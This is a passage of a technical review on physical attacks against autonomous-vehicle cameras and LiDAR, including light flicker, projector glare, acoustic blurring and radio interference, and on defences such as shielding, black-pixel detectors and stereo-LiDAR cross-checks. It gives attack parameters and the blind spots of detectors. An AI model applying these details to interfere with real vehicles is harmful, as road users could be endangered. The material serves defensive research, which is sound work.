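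In a scaled-down laboratory test, exposures of 1/750 second or shorter left the sign open to attack at all distances tested. At 1/500 second, the attack worked well only when the equivalent distance was under 17.5 metres. At 1/250 second, the software never gave the label the attacker wanted, though it still often misread the sign at short range. But a car crossing 10 metres ahead would blur across 5.6 pixels at 1/250 second, compared with 1.4 at 1/1000. Guo and colleagues consider exposures shorter than 1/500 second necessary on a moving vehicle, so lengthening the exposure to block the attack conflicts with ordinary driving.

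Focal length matters for the same reason. A telephoto lens spreads the sign over more rows and makes the stripes more distinct, and the attack worked better with longer lenses. A shorter lens reduces the problem, but the camera then can't read signs from as far away.

The remedy with the best road measurements is GhostBuster, software also by Guo and colleagues. It checks for colour changes that run straight across a sign, then uses a neural network to restore the sign's normal appearance. On pictures from real roads, it detected 95.9% of attacked signs, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. A second detector, a neural network trained on artificial stripes, found every attack in artificial pictures but only 73.8% on real roads.

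Restoration was less successful. It corrected the label of 70.8% of the misread signs and didn't spoil any clean ones. In 52.9% of the trials that covered a whole approach to a sign, the software with restoration misread the sign in less than a fifth of the frames. Detection and restoration together took 24.4 milliseconds on a computer common in automated vehicles, which is fast enough to finish between frames at 30 frames a second. Flickering street lamps could cause false alarms, although Guo and colleagues saw no stripes from them on signs when they surveyed a city.

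### Exposure control against glare

Automatic exposure can lose detail beside a bright light. Suppose a pixel can hold 4,000 electrons, and that a lamp would produce 64,000 and a pedestrian in the shade 48. To avoid saturating on the lamp, the camera cuts its exposure to a sixteenth. The pedestrian then produces only 3 electrons and is practically invisible.

*GhostImage* (2020) describes a projector attack that uses lens flare and automatic exposure, with success rates of up to 100% depending on the projector's distance. According to the later journal version, *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023), the projected patterns can create an object that isn't there or alter a real one.

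A designer could stop a small bright area, such as a lamp, from darkening the whole picture by limiting how far the exposure can fall or by setting it from the road area alone. The lamp would then overexpose more of its surroundings. The camera could also combine a short exposure, which captures the lamp, with a long one, which captures a pedestrian in a darker part of the scene. If it takes the two exposures one after the other, moving objects may have double edges in the combined picture.

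None of this helps if the attacker's light falls on the same pixels as the pedestrian. The amount of light reaching a pixel varies randomly by about its square root. For 64,000 electrons, that is 253 electrons, or five times the pedestrian's signal, so the pedestrian would be lost even in a pixel with unlimited capacity.

Lens coatings reduce flare. A ghost image forms when light reflects twice inside the lens. Bare glass reflects about 4% of the light at each surface, so a ghost has about 0.16% (0.04 × 0.04) of the original light. A coating that reflects 0.5% cuts this to 0.0025%, making the ghost 64 times fainter. An attacker can compensate with a brighter projector, but it will be harder to hide. No one seems to have measured how much coatings or exposure limits help against a deliberate attack.

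### Damping the stabiliser against sound

A stabilised camera measures its shaking with a gyroscope, which contains a microscopic mass on springs. Sound close to the springs' natural frequency makes the mass swing, so the gyroscope registers a rotation that isn't happening. The stabiliser compensates for this false rotation and blurs a picture that would have been sharp.

The blur grows with exposure time. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a false rotation of 0.5 radians a second shifts the picture by 5 pixels during an exposure of 1/100 second, and by half a pixel during one of 1/1000 second. Short exposures therefore reduce the blur from sound attacks, but they make flicker attacks easier.

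One proposed defence is to wrap the gyroscope in a cloth of fine metal fibres or surround it with a sound-absorbing structure. The wrapping takes up space and can't isolate the gyroscope completely. The gyroscope must be firmly connected to the camera to measure its movement, and sound that shakes the housing can reach the gyroscope through that connection.

An electronic filter could remove rapid vibrations from the gyroscope's signal, but only before the signal becomes digital. A gyroscope that takes 1,000 readings a second records a vibration of 1,010 cycles a second as one of 10 cycles a second, which no later filter can distinguish from real shaking. Filtering also delays the signal slightly, so the stabiliser reacts later.

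Other suggestions are a microphone to detect the attack and a second, purely digital stabilisation step based on the pixels. None of these has been tested as protection for a vehicle camera. The threat to cars is also uncertain, because the experiments disturbed phone cameras from about a metre away, not the cameras of a working automated vehicle.

The simplest protection is to leave the stabiliser out. A rigidly mounted camera with fixed focus and no motion correction doesn't have this weakness, although its pictures will be less sharp on rough roads. The blur is harder to accept on a small drone, which shakes more.

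### Shielding against radio interference

A metal enclosure or braided cable cover keeps radio waves out because currents in the metal cancel most of the field inside. If shielding reduces the field to a tenth, an attacker needs a hundred times the power or must come ten times closer. Shielding adds weight and cost, and it has weak points at connectors and the lens opening.

Shortening the cable doesn't always reduce interference. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested cables from 16 to 100 centimetres and found the weakest disturbance at 100, with stronger ones at 30 and 75. A wire picks up the most interference when its length suits the wavelength, so a designer has to measure the effect on the finished camera. Optical fibre would remove the long metal conductor, but the circuits at both ends would still need shielding.

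### Using covered pixels as an alarm

Shielding leaks, so a camera also needs a way to detect interference that gets in. The detector by Zhang, Yang and colleagues uses optically black pixels, a strip at the edge of many sensors that the manufacturer covers to block light. The camera normally uses these pixels to measure its own electronic noise and subtract it from the picture. Scenery and sunlight affect only the image, but radio interference also disturbs the black pixels, because they have the same electronics as the other pixels and the sensor exposes and reads them row by row along with the image.

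The method calculates the standard deviation of the black pixels' values, or how widely they scatter, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. The standard deviation averaged 1.5 without interference and 40.4 with it. Without interference, it stayed stable from 14 to 50 °C. The black pixels also revealed some interference too weak to leave clearly visible stripes. The table gives the results for four sensors at the equal error rate.

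| Sensor | Columns of black pixels | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 16 | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| IMX708 | 4 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| IMX378 | 4 | 98.8% | 1.2% |

The area under the curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, ranged from 0.980 to 0.996. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked frame looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

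The check takes 0.135 milliseconds a frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, or 0.4% of the time available at 30 frames a second. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tried neural networks on the black pixels. The results were nearly perfect, but the networks took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds a frame, which is too slow for live video.

They argue that an attacker who alters many rows has almost no chance of escaping detection. If the chance of passing unnoticed is p for one row, it is pʳ for r rows. With p = 0.9 and 100 rows, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. They apply the same reasoning to successive frames and calculate that the chance of missing an attack for a full second is about 10⁻⁴⁷. Both calculations assume that errors are independent, but interference that couples weakly into the black pixels in one frame will probably do so in the next.

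The experiments had other limits. Camera makers rarely give outsiders access to the black pixels, so the researchers imitated them by covering ordinary pixels with opaque material. Their antenna was never more than 20 centimetres from the sensor, and at that distance the interference no longer affected the picture. They expect the detector to work against stronger transmitters farther away, because it responds to the disturbance, not its source. The shortest burst they tried lasted about a fifth of a frame, or hundreds of rows, so the results don't cover interference brief enough to miss most of the black pixels. They also didn't test CCD sensors.

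The method needs no new parts, but it does need the manufacturer's cooperation. Either the camera's own image processor must run the check, or an update must give the vehicle's software access to the black pixels. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that a leading sensor manufacturer has confirmed this is feasible.

### A lens that blurs what is close to it

*Learned split-spectrum metalens for obstruction-free broadband imaging in the visible* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a lens that makes dirt on the cover less visible in the picture, whereas the other measures keep out light, sound or radio waves. A metalens is a flat piece of glass patterned with structures smaller than a wavelength of light, which bend light as a curved lens would. It could make cameras for drones and small robots thinner.

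Any lens focused on the distance blurs things close to it, but a metalens does this unreliably because its focus changes with colour. If it focuses distant light of wavelength λ₀ at focal length f, it also focuses light of a longer wavelength λ from an object at distance

z = λ₀ × f / (λ − λ₀).

With λ₀ = 450 nanometres and f = 4 millimetres, the lens focuses 490-nanometre light from objects 45 millimetres away, roughly where the cover is. The camera then records the road sharply in one shade of blue and the dirt on the cover sharply in another.

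Yoon and colleagues added a filter that passes one band of wavelengths each for red, green and blue, and blocks the wavelengths at which nearby dirt would appear sharp. They then used a computer to optimise the lens pattern so that, in the remaining light, distant objects stay sharp and near ones blur. A neural network cleans up the resulting image.

They compared the lens with two other metalenses under obstruction. The new lens's mean squared error, the average squared difference from the true picture, was about a third of a conventional metalens's. They also used standard software to label street scenes from a driving dataset and scored how well the labelled areas overlapped the true ones, with 1 being perfect. The new lens scored 0.67, and the other two scored 0.47 and 0.46.

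These comparisons don't show that this lens beats the ordinary glass lens of a vehicle camera, which doesn't have the same focusing problem. The lens is only 2.5 millimetres across, and the filter blocks part of the light. Yoon and colleagues made the lens by drawing its pattern with an electron beam, and they leave mass production and better performance in low light to future work. They also did not test whether it would survive the years of heat, cold and vibration that a vehicle lens must withstand.

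A camera with a small lens opening can see past only small specks on its cover. Light from a distant point crosses the cover in a beam as wide as the lens opening. A speck half a millimetre across blocks about 4% of a 2.5-millimetre beam, and the rest still forms a picture. A patch of mud 3 millimetres across can block the whole beam, and then no lens design can recover what is behind it.

The lens's benefit against deliberate attacks is also doubtful. The spots from an adversarial sticker are already out of focus when they mislead the software. The streak from a scratch is scattered lamplight, so blurring the scratch wouldn't remove the streak. Yoon and colleagues tested the lens against obstructions such as dirt and raindrops, but not against either attack.

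## Comparing cameras with each other and with LiDAR

Comparing a camera with another sensor can detect interference whatever its cause, provided that the interference changes only one sensor's measurement. Filters and shielding each block one kind of interference, and checks on a single camera's images miss errors that look natural. Distance is a good quantity to compare because a LiDAR measures it directly and a pair of cameras can calculate it.

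The most complete published method, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, is designed to catch lasers shone into cameras and false pulses sent to a LiDAR. It first detects that something is wrong and then identifies which sensor is responsible.

### Two distance maps from three sensors

Detection needs at least three sensors, either a LiDAR and two cameras or three cameras. One camera serves as the reference, and the method produces two disparity maps from its viewpoint. With a LiDAR and two cameras, it has five steps:

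1. Stereo software matches the reference image with the other camera's image and calculates a disparity for every pixel.
2. The method projects the LiDAR's points onto the reference image and converts each distance z into the disparity that the cameras should measure, d = f × b / z.
3. It compares the two disparities, d₁ and d₂, at each pixel where the LiDAR supplied a point.
4. It counts a pixel as inconsistent if |d₁ − d₂| > 3 pixels and |d₁ − d₂| / min(d₁, d₂) > 5%.
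5. It divides the number of inconsistent pixels by the number compared, and raises an alarm if this share, the disparity error, exceeds a threshold.

For example, disparities of 40 and 36 pixels are inconsistent because they differ by 4 pixels, which is 11% of the smaller value. Disparities of 100 and 96 also differ by 4 pixels, but that is only 4.2% of 96, so they pass. The 5% rule changes the result of the 3-pixel rule only when both disparities are above 60 pixels, which means the object is very close.

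With three cameras, the reference camera forms a stereo pair with each of the other two. The pairs usually have different spacings, so the method rescales one pair's map before comparing the two.

A designer picks a false-alarm rate, r, and sets the threshold so that a share r of the samples from healthy recordings lies above it. This needs no recordings of attacks, but the false-alarm rate on the road could differ from the rate in those recordings. At ten comparisons a second, even a 1% rate would mean 360 false alarms an hour.

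Zhang and colleagues estimated depth with stereo software rather than a model that uses a single image because stereo is more accurate. They cite errors below 2% for PSMNet, the stereo network they used, and about 9% for one of the best single-image models at the time. A less accurate depth map would disagree with the LiDAR more often in normal driving, so the threshold would have to be higher.

### Detection results on recorded driving

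The tests used 1,000 sets of sensor data from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings made with one LiDAR and four cameras. Zhang and colleagues simulated a laser attack by drawing a round, bright blot on the camera image. They simulated a LiDAR attack by adding a false obstacle 2.5 metres wide to the point cloud. They tried all seven combinations of attacked sensors in each group of three sensors.

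For comparison, they built a simpler check that works on whole objects. It draws boxes around the vehicles it finds in each of two sensors' data, then looks for mismatches between the two sets. Two boxes match if their overlap, the shared area divided by the total area they cover, is large enough. The table gives average detection rates.

| Method | LiDAR and two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|
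| Disparity, r = 0% | 99.46% | 99.94% |
| Disparity, r = 1% | 99.89% | 99.97% |
| Disparity, r = 5% | 99.91% | 100% |
| Objects, required overlap 0.5 | 65.32% | 67.17% |
| Objects, required overlap 0.7 | 59.54% | 63.39% |

Detection hardly depends on r because the disparity error was much higher in attacked data than in healthy data. With a LiDAR and two cameras, the error was below 20% in most healthy cases and above 25% in most attacks. With three cameras, it was below 10% in almost all healthy cases and above 12.5% in 99% of attacks. Zhang and colleagues think three cameras did slightly better because the same software produced both maps and there were more pixels to compare.

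The gap of more than 30 percentage points between the two approaches is partly due to what counts as a success. The object check tends to fail when the blot covers no important object or only part of one, so some of the attacks it misses might not have changed how the car drove. The comparison also doesn't include a false-alarm rate for the object check.

### Finding the bad sensor

To find out which sensor is wrong, Zhang and colleagues run the comparison on several overlapping sets of three. Let s be 1 for a sensor under attack and 0 for a healthy one. In a system with n cameras, every set contains the same reference camera, number n, plus two other sensors, i and j. The method assumes that

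alarm(i, j, n) = sᵢ OR sⱼ OR sₙ,

so a set raises an alarm if at least one of its sensors is bad, and stays quiet only if all three are healthy.

A car with a LiDAR and three cameras (A, B and C, with C as the reference) has three sets to compare, and each single fault gives a different pattern.

| Sensor under attack | LiDAR, A and C | LiDAR, B and C | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
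| LiDAR | Alarm | Alarm | Quiet |
| Camera A | Alarm | Quiet | Alarm |
| Camera B | Quiet | Alarm | Alarm |
| Camera C | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

If only the first and third sets raise an alarm, the fault is in A, because no alarm from the second set rules out the LiDAR, B and C. If all three sets raise an alarm, the fault must be in C, because a fault in any other single sensor would leave one set without an alarm.

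With more cameras, the method can find more than one bad sensor. Adding a camera D as the reference gives six sets. If A and D are both under attack, all six sets raise an alarm, so the method marks D as bad, removes it and restarts with C as the reference. This leaves the four-sensor case in the table, where the pattern of alarms identifies A.

The limit is n − 2 bad sensors because three must be healthy. A LiDAR and n cameras make n + 1 sensors, so n − 2 bad ones leave three healthy. If the reference is healthy, these three form a set that raises no alarm. The reference must therefore be bad if every set raises an alarm.

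If more sensors are under attack than the method's limit allows, its identification can be worse than none. Suppose the LiDAR and camera A are both under attack in the four-sensor car. Each of the three sets contains at least one of them, so all three raise an alarm, and the method wrongly identifies camera C as the attacked sensor. A car that acted on this result would discard a working camera and keep both attacked sensors.

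Identification is also more sensitive to false alarms than detection is. The table shows how often the method identified the right sensor in the four-sensor tests.

| Designated false-alarm rate | LiDAR attacked | A attacked | B attacked | C attacked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 93.4% | 95.6% | 96.30% |
| 1% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 98.15% |
| 5% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 100% | 95.75% |

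The best average came at a rate of 1%. At higher rates, the one set that should not raise an alarm is more likely to raise one too, and the method then attributes the attack to C. This is also why attacks on C itself become easier to identify as the rate rises.

These tests attacked only one sensor at a time. For several bad sensors, Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that assumes every set containing a bad sensor raises an alarm. A weak attack can break that assumption. Suppose only the set with the LiDAR, A and C raises an alarm. No single fault in the table gives this pattern, but the published procedure would still identify a sensor as faulty, either A or the LiDAR, depending on which set without an alarm it started from. A safer design would report that it can't identify the fault and wait for more frames.

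For vehicles with too few sensors to show which one is wrong, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the vehicle's movement. Software would then flag the sensor whose data differs more from the prediction as probably unreliable. This works better against a laser that comes on suddenly than against a sticker that has been on the lens since the start of the journey, because the sticker would already have influenced the prediction.

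Zhang (2022), in *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked LiDAR data by comparing scans from neighbouring connected cars. Mobile networks can't carry complete point clouds, so the cars exchange only the regions likely to contain objects. Because the cars scan a parked car from different sides, the method adds a mirror image of each scan to fill in the missing half. Zhang describes the accuracy in preliminary tests as fair. The method covers only attacks on LiDAR and needs another equipped car nearby.

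### Errors that cover too little of the picture

The simulated blots had radii of 187 to 375 pixels on images of 1242 × 375 pixels. Even the smallest could cover 24% of the picture, and the largest would, by calculation, cover 58% if centred. The detection rates above 99% therefore apply to attacks that anyone looking at the picture would notice.

Zhang and colleagues then tried smaller blots on one camera of a stereo pair, with r at 1%. The detection rate passed 90% when the blot covered 23.7% of the picture, but was low for blots covering 5% to 15%. They consider the low rate acceptable because an object detector, YOLOv3, still found vehicles well at those sizes. Its average precision fell to 54% when the blot covered 23.7%.

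That argument is weaker against an attacker who aims at a particular part of the view. Average precision is calculated over all the vehicles in thousands of pictures, and a small blot would miss most of those vehicles, so a blot over the one pedestrian in the car's path would barely change the average.

An error in the distance to one car affects even less of the picture. The paper doesn't give the focal length or camera spacing, but about 721 pixels and 0.54 metres are commonly quoted for KITTI. At that focal length, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high measures about 65 × 54 pixels from 20 metres away, or 0.75% of the picture. Its share of the compared pixels could be larger, because the LiDAR gets no returns from the sky, but would probably still be only 1% or 2%.

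Suppose that 10% of pixels disagree in a healthy frame and that the threshold is 20%. Even if every pixel on that car were wrong, the disparity error would rise to about 12% at most, which would not trigger the alarm. To reach the threshold, the car would have to fill at least a tenth of the picture, which would put it about 5.5 metres away. These figures are calculated from the published rule, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a misjudged car.

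One remedy is to calculate the disparity error separately for each object. A streak that changed a car's apparent distance would then make most of the pixels in that car's box inconsistent, even if the box was small. The boxes should come from the LiDAR as well as the camera, in case the camera fails to detect the car.

This has two drawbacks. First, each object gets few LiDAR points. Assuming the LiDAR's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically and 0.2 degrees horizontally, the car gets about 280 points at 20 metres and only about 30 at 60 metres. Second, as with PercepGuard, checking each object separately causes more false alarms on a busy street.

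### Errors that are too far away

Checking each object separately would still leave the 3-pixel limit, which allows larger errors in metres as distance grows. In the strongest daytime result of He and colleagues, a scratch made a car about 20 metres away appear about 26 metres away. With the same assumed focal length and spacing, the car's disparity would fall from 19.5 pixels to 15.0. This 4.5-pixel drop exceeds the limit, so the method would flag the car's pixels.

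If the same 30% error makes a car at 50 metres appear to be at 65, the disparity falls from 7.8 pixels to 6.0. That difference of 1.8 pixels is small enough for every pixel to pass. The next table gives the largest errors that would pass at each distance, assuming the sensors are otherwise perfect.

| True distance | True disparity | Nearest false distance that passes | Farthest false distance that passes |
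|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 38.9 pixels | 9.3 m | 10.8 m |
| 20 m | 19.5 pixels | 17.3 m | 23.6 m |
| 30 m | 13.0 pixels | 24.4 m | 39.0 m |
| 50 m | 7.8 pixels | 36.1 m | 81.3 m |
| 100 m | 3.9 pixels | 56.5 m | Over 400 m |

Beyond about 130 metres, the true disparity is less than 3 pixels, so an object could appear infinitely far away without being flagged. The check is therefore useful for parking and city traffic but weak on a motorway, where a car needs accurate distances much farther ahead.

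Tightening the limit to one pixel would reduce the farthest that a car at 50 metres could falsely appear from 81 to 57 metres, but ordinary matching errors would exceed the limit more often. Placing the cameras a metre apart would reduce that distance to 63 metres without changing the limit, though a small drone, unlike a car, doesn't have room for this.

The SLASH result also came from a model that estimates distance from one image, whereas this method checks the output of stereo software. A car that uses the single-image estimate to decide when to brake would have to compare that estimate with the LiDAR. If it checked only the stereo map, the map could be correct and the check would raise no alarm, even though the car was using the wrong distance.

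The method may work better against an added lens. A lens that shrinks one camera's image to 90% of its size moves a point 300 pixels from the centre by 30 pixels, ten times the limit. The shift covers a large part of the picture, so even a whole-image threshold could catch it. A camera sticker's faint spots don't move anything in the image, and stereo software may match the picture correctly through them. No published test of the method covers an added lens, a sticker or a scratch.

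### Two cameras that make one measurement

The two lenses of a stereo camera may not provide a reliable check on each other. He et al. recorded a scene using a commercial stereo camera, an Intel RealSense, with clean glass covers over both lenses, then replaced one cover with a scratched one and left everything else unchanged. With clean covers, the measured distance was stable and close to the true one. With the scratched cover, the camera measured the area affected by the streak as a continuous surface about 2 metres away, although the real surface was 21 metres away.

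The clean camera didn't help because stereo software needs both images to calculate a single distance. If either image is wrong, the distance may be wrong too, and there is no second distance to compare it with. A stereo pair is also more likely than a single camera to be affected by a damaged cover, since damage to either one is enough. If each cover has a 1% chance of damage, the chance that at least one is damaged is about 2%.

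The steps of stereo matching suggest how a thin streak can appear as a surface in the depth map. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) divides the process into four stages: extracting features from both images, scoring how well they match at each possible shift, combining the scores of neighbouring pixels, and picking a disparity. Combining scores normally removes isolated errors, but a streak gives many neighbouring pixels similar false evidence, so this stage may spread the error instead.

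Small stereo cameras are also sensitive to slight mismatches. In an illustrative camera with a focal length of 640 pixels and lenses 5 centimetres apart, a surface 21 metres away has a disparity of 1.5 pixels and one 2 metres away has a disparity of 16 pixels. So a mismatch of 14.5 pixels is enough to cause the error that He and colleagues saw. On a KITTI-sized pair, the same error would take a mismatch of 176 pixels.

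He and colleagues report only one such comparison, which shows that this failure can happen but not how often. A false surface at 2 metres would also be more likely to cause needless braking than a collision. LiDAR readings would immediately contradict the false surface, though a whole-image threshold might still miss a small one.

Adding cameras doesn't help if the system doesn't compare their images. In the LensAttack experiments, Zhou and colleagues put the extra lens in front of the middle of three front cameras and joined the three images. The depth model still gave false distances for the affected part of the joined image, because it never checks one camera's image against another's.

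#### Light aimed at both cameras

An attacker can also interfere with both cameras in a stereo pair at once. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, shone lights into both lenses so that the stereo software matched two different lights, or the flare they caused, as if they were one object. This produced false obstacles on two commercial stereo cameras and a DJI drone, at apparent distances from half a metre to 16 metres. The attack worked from up to 15 metres away at night and, in most daytime tests, from up to 7 or 8 metres. A drone stopped in mid-air while its pilot was still pushing the throttle forward.

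One of the two cameras was a RealSense, which can also measure distance by projecting an infrared pattern onto the scene and calculating depth from the way the pattern deforms. Zhou and colleagues ran the attack with this feature off and on, indoors and outdoors, and the false obstacle appeared every time. They suspect that the strong light washed out the infrared pattern. If so, this is a common-mode failure, because the light that created the false obstacle also disabled the measurement that should have corrected the error.

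The researchers expect that a LiDAR might defeat the attack, but they did not test one. They also note that a vehicle designed to put safety first may brake for a false obstacle even when some of its sensors disagree. Other defences looked limited. A polarising filter reduced glare from the sun but not light aimed into the lens. A lens hood would stop only the flare from lights outside the camera's view, and would narrow that view. Checking for overexposed pixels seems more promising, although headlights and low sun overexpose pixels too.

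A third camera at a different spacing might expose the false match. Every pair of cameras measures the same distance to a real object, whereas two lights mistaken for one object would generally appear at different distances to a narrow pair and a wide pair. The three-camera method of Zhang and colleagues makes this comparison, but its simulated blots did not include two lights placed to imitate an object. An attacker could also try to light up the third camera.

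Stereo software can also check its own results by matching the left image to the right one, then the right to the left, and rejecting pixels where the two results differ. This removes many accidental mismatches, but it is unlikely to be enough here because two bright lights may be each other's best match.

### Overlap, calibration and timing

All these comparisons require sensors that observe the same thing at the same time from known positions. Otherwise, even healthy sensors give conflicting readings.

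The first condition is that the sensors' views overlap. Even two cameras that face the same way don't share their whole view. With the KITTI figures assumed above, an object 5 metres away has a disparity of 78 pixels, so at that distance a strip 78 pixels wide at the edge of one image has no counterpart in the other. Cameras that face different ways share much less. Two that each cover 80 degrees and point 60 degrees apart have only 20 degrees in common. A car with one camera on each side may therefore have no three sensors that see the same stretch of road, and would need extra cameras or another LiDAR for this method to cover its sides.

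Calibration is the record of where each sensor sits and which way it points. If one camera of the KITTI pair turned sideways by 0.24 degrees, every disparity would shift by about 3 pixels, enough to put everything beyond 6.5 metres at the error limit. A knock in a car park or a replacement cover could cause such a shift. The pattern of errors would help a technician find the cause, because a turned camera shifts the whole picture by a similar amount, while a streak or a blot affects one area.

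The timing requirement is just as strict. A car crossing 10 metres ahead at 50 km/h moves 3 pixels across the image in 3 milliseconds. If one camera takes its picture 10 milliseconds after the other, the car moves 10 pixels, and stereo software places it at either 8.0 or 13.5 metres, depending on its direction. The two cameras therefore need a common trigger.

A LiDAR that scans the scene point by point can't measure it all at one instant. During a scan lasting a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres. Software can correct for its own vehicle's known movement, but it has to estimate other cars' speeds.

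An attacker might tamper with the timing of the sensor data instead of the images, which is the subject of *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025). The cross-check would then report a disagreement between two working sensors, and the identification step might disable one of them. A system should therefore check the sensors' clocks before treating a camera as faulty.

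### Later checks across cameras and frames

More recent work also compares sensor data over time. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) looks for data that are inconsistent across space or from one moment to the next, and is meant to do so in real time.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do something similar with three front cameras with overlapping views. The network turns each picture into a short list of numbers, relates the three cameras to one another, and then relates the current frame to the previous one. It outputs one of four labels: normal, blur caused by sound, digitally added ghost objects, or coloured strips caused by radio interference. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' method, it doesn't need distances, LiDAR or exact calibration.

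It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds for each on a graphics processor. The test was easier than that result suggests, because it ran entirely in the CARLA simulator, used the same three kinds of attack the network had trained on, and included no attacker trying to get around the network. The result gives little idea of how well the network would detect interference it had not trained on, such as a scratch.

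It is also unclear how much the comparison between cameras contributed. The attacks altered all three cameras' pictures, so the network could have learned what blur and coloured strips look like without comparing views. CyberDet, an earlier detector designed for classifying images, reached 98.1% on the same data. A better test of a cross-check would alter the pictures from one camera at a time and measure how often the network identifies that camera.

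In the same simulations, Sahu and colleagues blurred only one frame in eleven, or about two a second, and one automated driver's driving score on the test route fell from 100 to 36, with two collisions. A check that reduces false alarms by waiting for, say, three in a row would never react to such an attack. One that counts alarms over several seconds could, although it would react later.

Comparing sensors does not help if they agree on something false. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated an attacker who creates a false object in the camera image and a matching cluster of LiDAR points in the same place. Khan inserted both into the data without building the equipment, so the study does not show how hard it would be to line them up on a real road. To pass the disparity check as well, the false object would have to appear in both stereo cameras, shifted by the right number of pixels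 for its supposed distance. At 20 metres, an attacker would have to get that shift right to within 3 pixels, but at 100 metres almost any small shift would pass.

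## What combining cameras with radar and LiDAR does and does not protect

Cars with cameras, radar and LiDAR usually combine the sensors' data because together they detect more objects than any single sensor. Protection against interference is at best a side effect, and its extent depends on the stage at which the software combines the data and how it learned to do so.

### Where the data meet

Early fusion joins the sensors' data before most of the processing, for example by attaching the colour of the matching pixel to each LiDAR point. In mid-level fusion, a separate neural network for each sensor turns its data into features (numbers that describe each part of the scene). Another network then merges the features and uses them to detect objects. Late fusion combines the sensors' results near the end, typically by merging the lists of objects that each sensor's software has produced.

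Many recent research models use mid-level fusion. *CRN* (2023), for example, describes a camera-radar model that places features from six cameras on an overhead map of the ground, using radar to help determine each feature's distance. The model then adds the radar's own features and detects objects on the combined map. It doesn't produce a separate list of what the cameras found, so the designer would have to add a second output to compare the cameras with the radar.

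Late fusion keeps a separate list of detections for each sensor, but it needs a rule for merging the lists. Khan and colleagues describe a common rule that treats a camera detection and a LiDAR detection as the same object if their boxes overlap enough in the image. The designer still has to decide how the system handles an object that only one sensor detects.

Suppose each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians and reports a false one in 1% of frames, and that their errors are independent. If the car accepts anything that either sensor reports, it misses 0.25% of pedestrians (0.05 × 0.05) but reports a false one in about 2% of frames, and an attacker can add a false object by fooling the camera alone. If the car requires both sensors to agree, false pedestrians almost disappear, but it misses 9.75% of real ones, and an attacker can hide a pedestrian by blinding the camera.

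Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, merge detections with fixed rules. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, explain that such rules are easier to inspect than a neural network and let developers easily add safety rules by hand. Merging features before detection can be more accurate, so most research models do that.

### Why a fused model can depend on one sensor

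A neural network learns to combine sensor data by training on recordings, and in nearly all of them every sensor works. Training rewards accuracy on those recordings, so the network learns how informative each sensor usually is, but it isn't rewarded for detecting when a camera is not working properly.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a camera and a radar both estimate how far a pedestrian stands to one side, with typical errors of σ_c = 0.2 metres and σ_r = 0.6 metres. If the fused estimate gives the camera a weight of w and the radar 1 − w, and their errors are independent, its average squared error is

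w² × σ_c² + (1 − w)² × σ_r².

This is smallest when

w = σ_r² / (σ_c² + σ_r²) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9.

The best fixed weighting for healthy sensors therefore gives the camera 90% of the influence. If someone adds a lens that shifts the camera's estimate by a metre, the fused estimate shifts by 90 centimetres, even though the radar is still right. A real network combines its inputs in a far more complicated way, but training still makes it rely more on the more informative sensor.

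A model that has LiDAR often depends on it instead of the camera. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested this by removing sensor data from nuScenes recordings. It scored the models by mean average precision, which averages the detection score over several kinds of object. Without the front camera, the fusion model TransFusion fell only from 0.669 to 0.653. Without any LiDAR data, TransFusion and the two other fusion models scored zero, even though all the cameras still worked.

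TransFusion thus resists interference with a camera because it hardly uses the camera to find objects. MVX-Net, another camera-LiDAR model, relies more on its cameras, and its score fell from 0.610 to 0.478 when the front one was missing. So a vehicle's sensor list isn't enough to judge how well it would cope with a damaged lens.

### Camera-radar models with a disturbed camera

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* measured how interference affects five camera-radar models. Two of them, CRN and RADIANT, detect objects, and the other three estimate distances. The researchers altered nuScenes recordings in software, disturbing the camera or the radar but never both. The eight camera disturbances were three ordinary kinds of blur, four kinds of motion blur like those that sound can cause in a stabilised camera, and a simulation of LensAttack. The three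 radar disturbances falsified distances, added false points or removed real ones.

The table shows some of the results as changes from the undisturbed score. Lower scores are worse for the two detection models, but higher scores are worse for the three distance models.

| Model | Measure | Weakest vertical motion blur | Strongest vertical motion blur | Strongest Gaussian blur | 70% of radar points removed | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
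|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection score | −20% | −25% | −25% | −3% | −4% |
| CRN | Detection score | −14% | −25% | −25% | −3% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | Distance error | +48% | +175% | +130% | +4% | +21% |
| DORN | Distance error | +104% | +333% | +96% | +2% | +17% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +251% | +412% | +417% | +3% | +13% |

Under the strongest Gaussian blur, which smooths the image evenly in all directions, mean average precision fell from 0.473 to 0.353 for CRN and from 0.363 to 0.272 for RADIANT, even though the radar was working. The researchers attribute these losses to designs that rely mainly on the dense camera image and use the much sparser radar data as a supplement. Detection models often look for objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that match those objects, which also filters out many false radar points.

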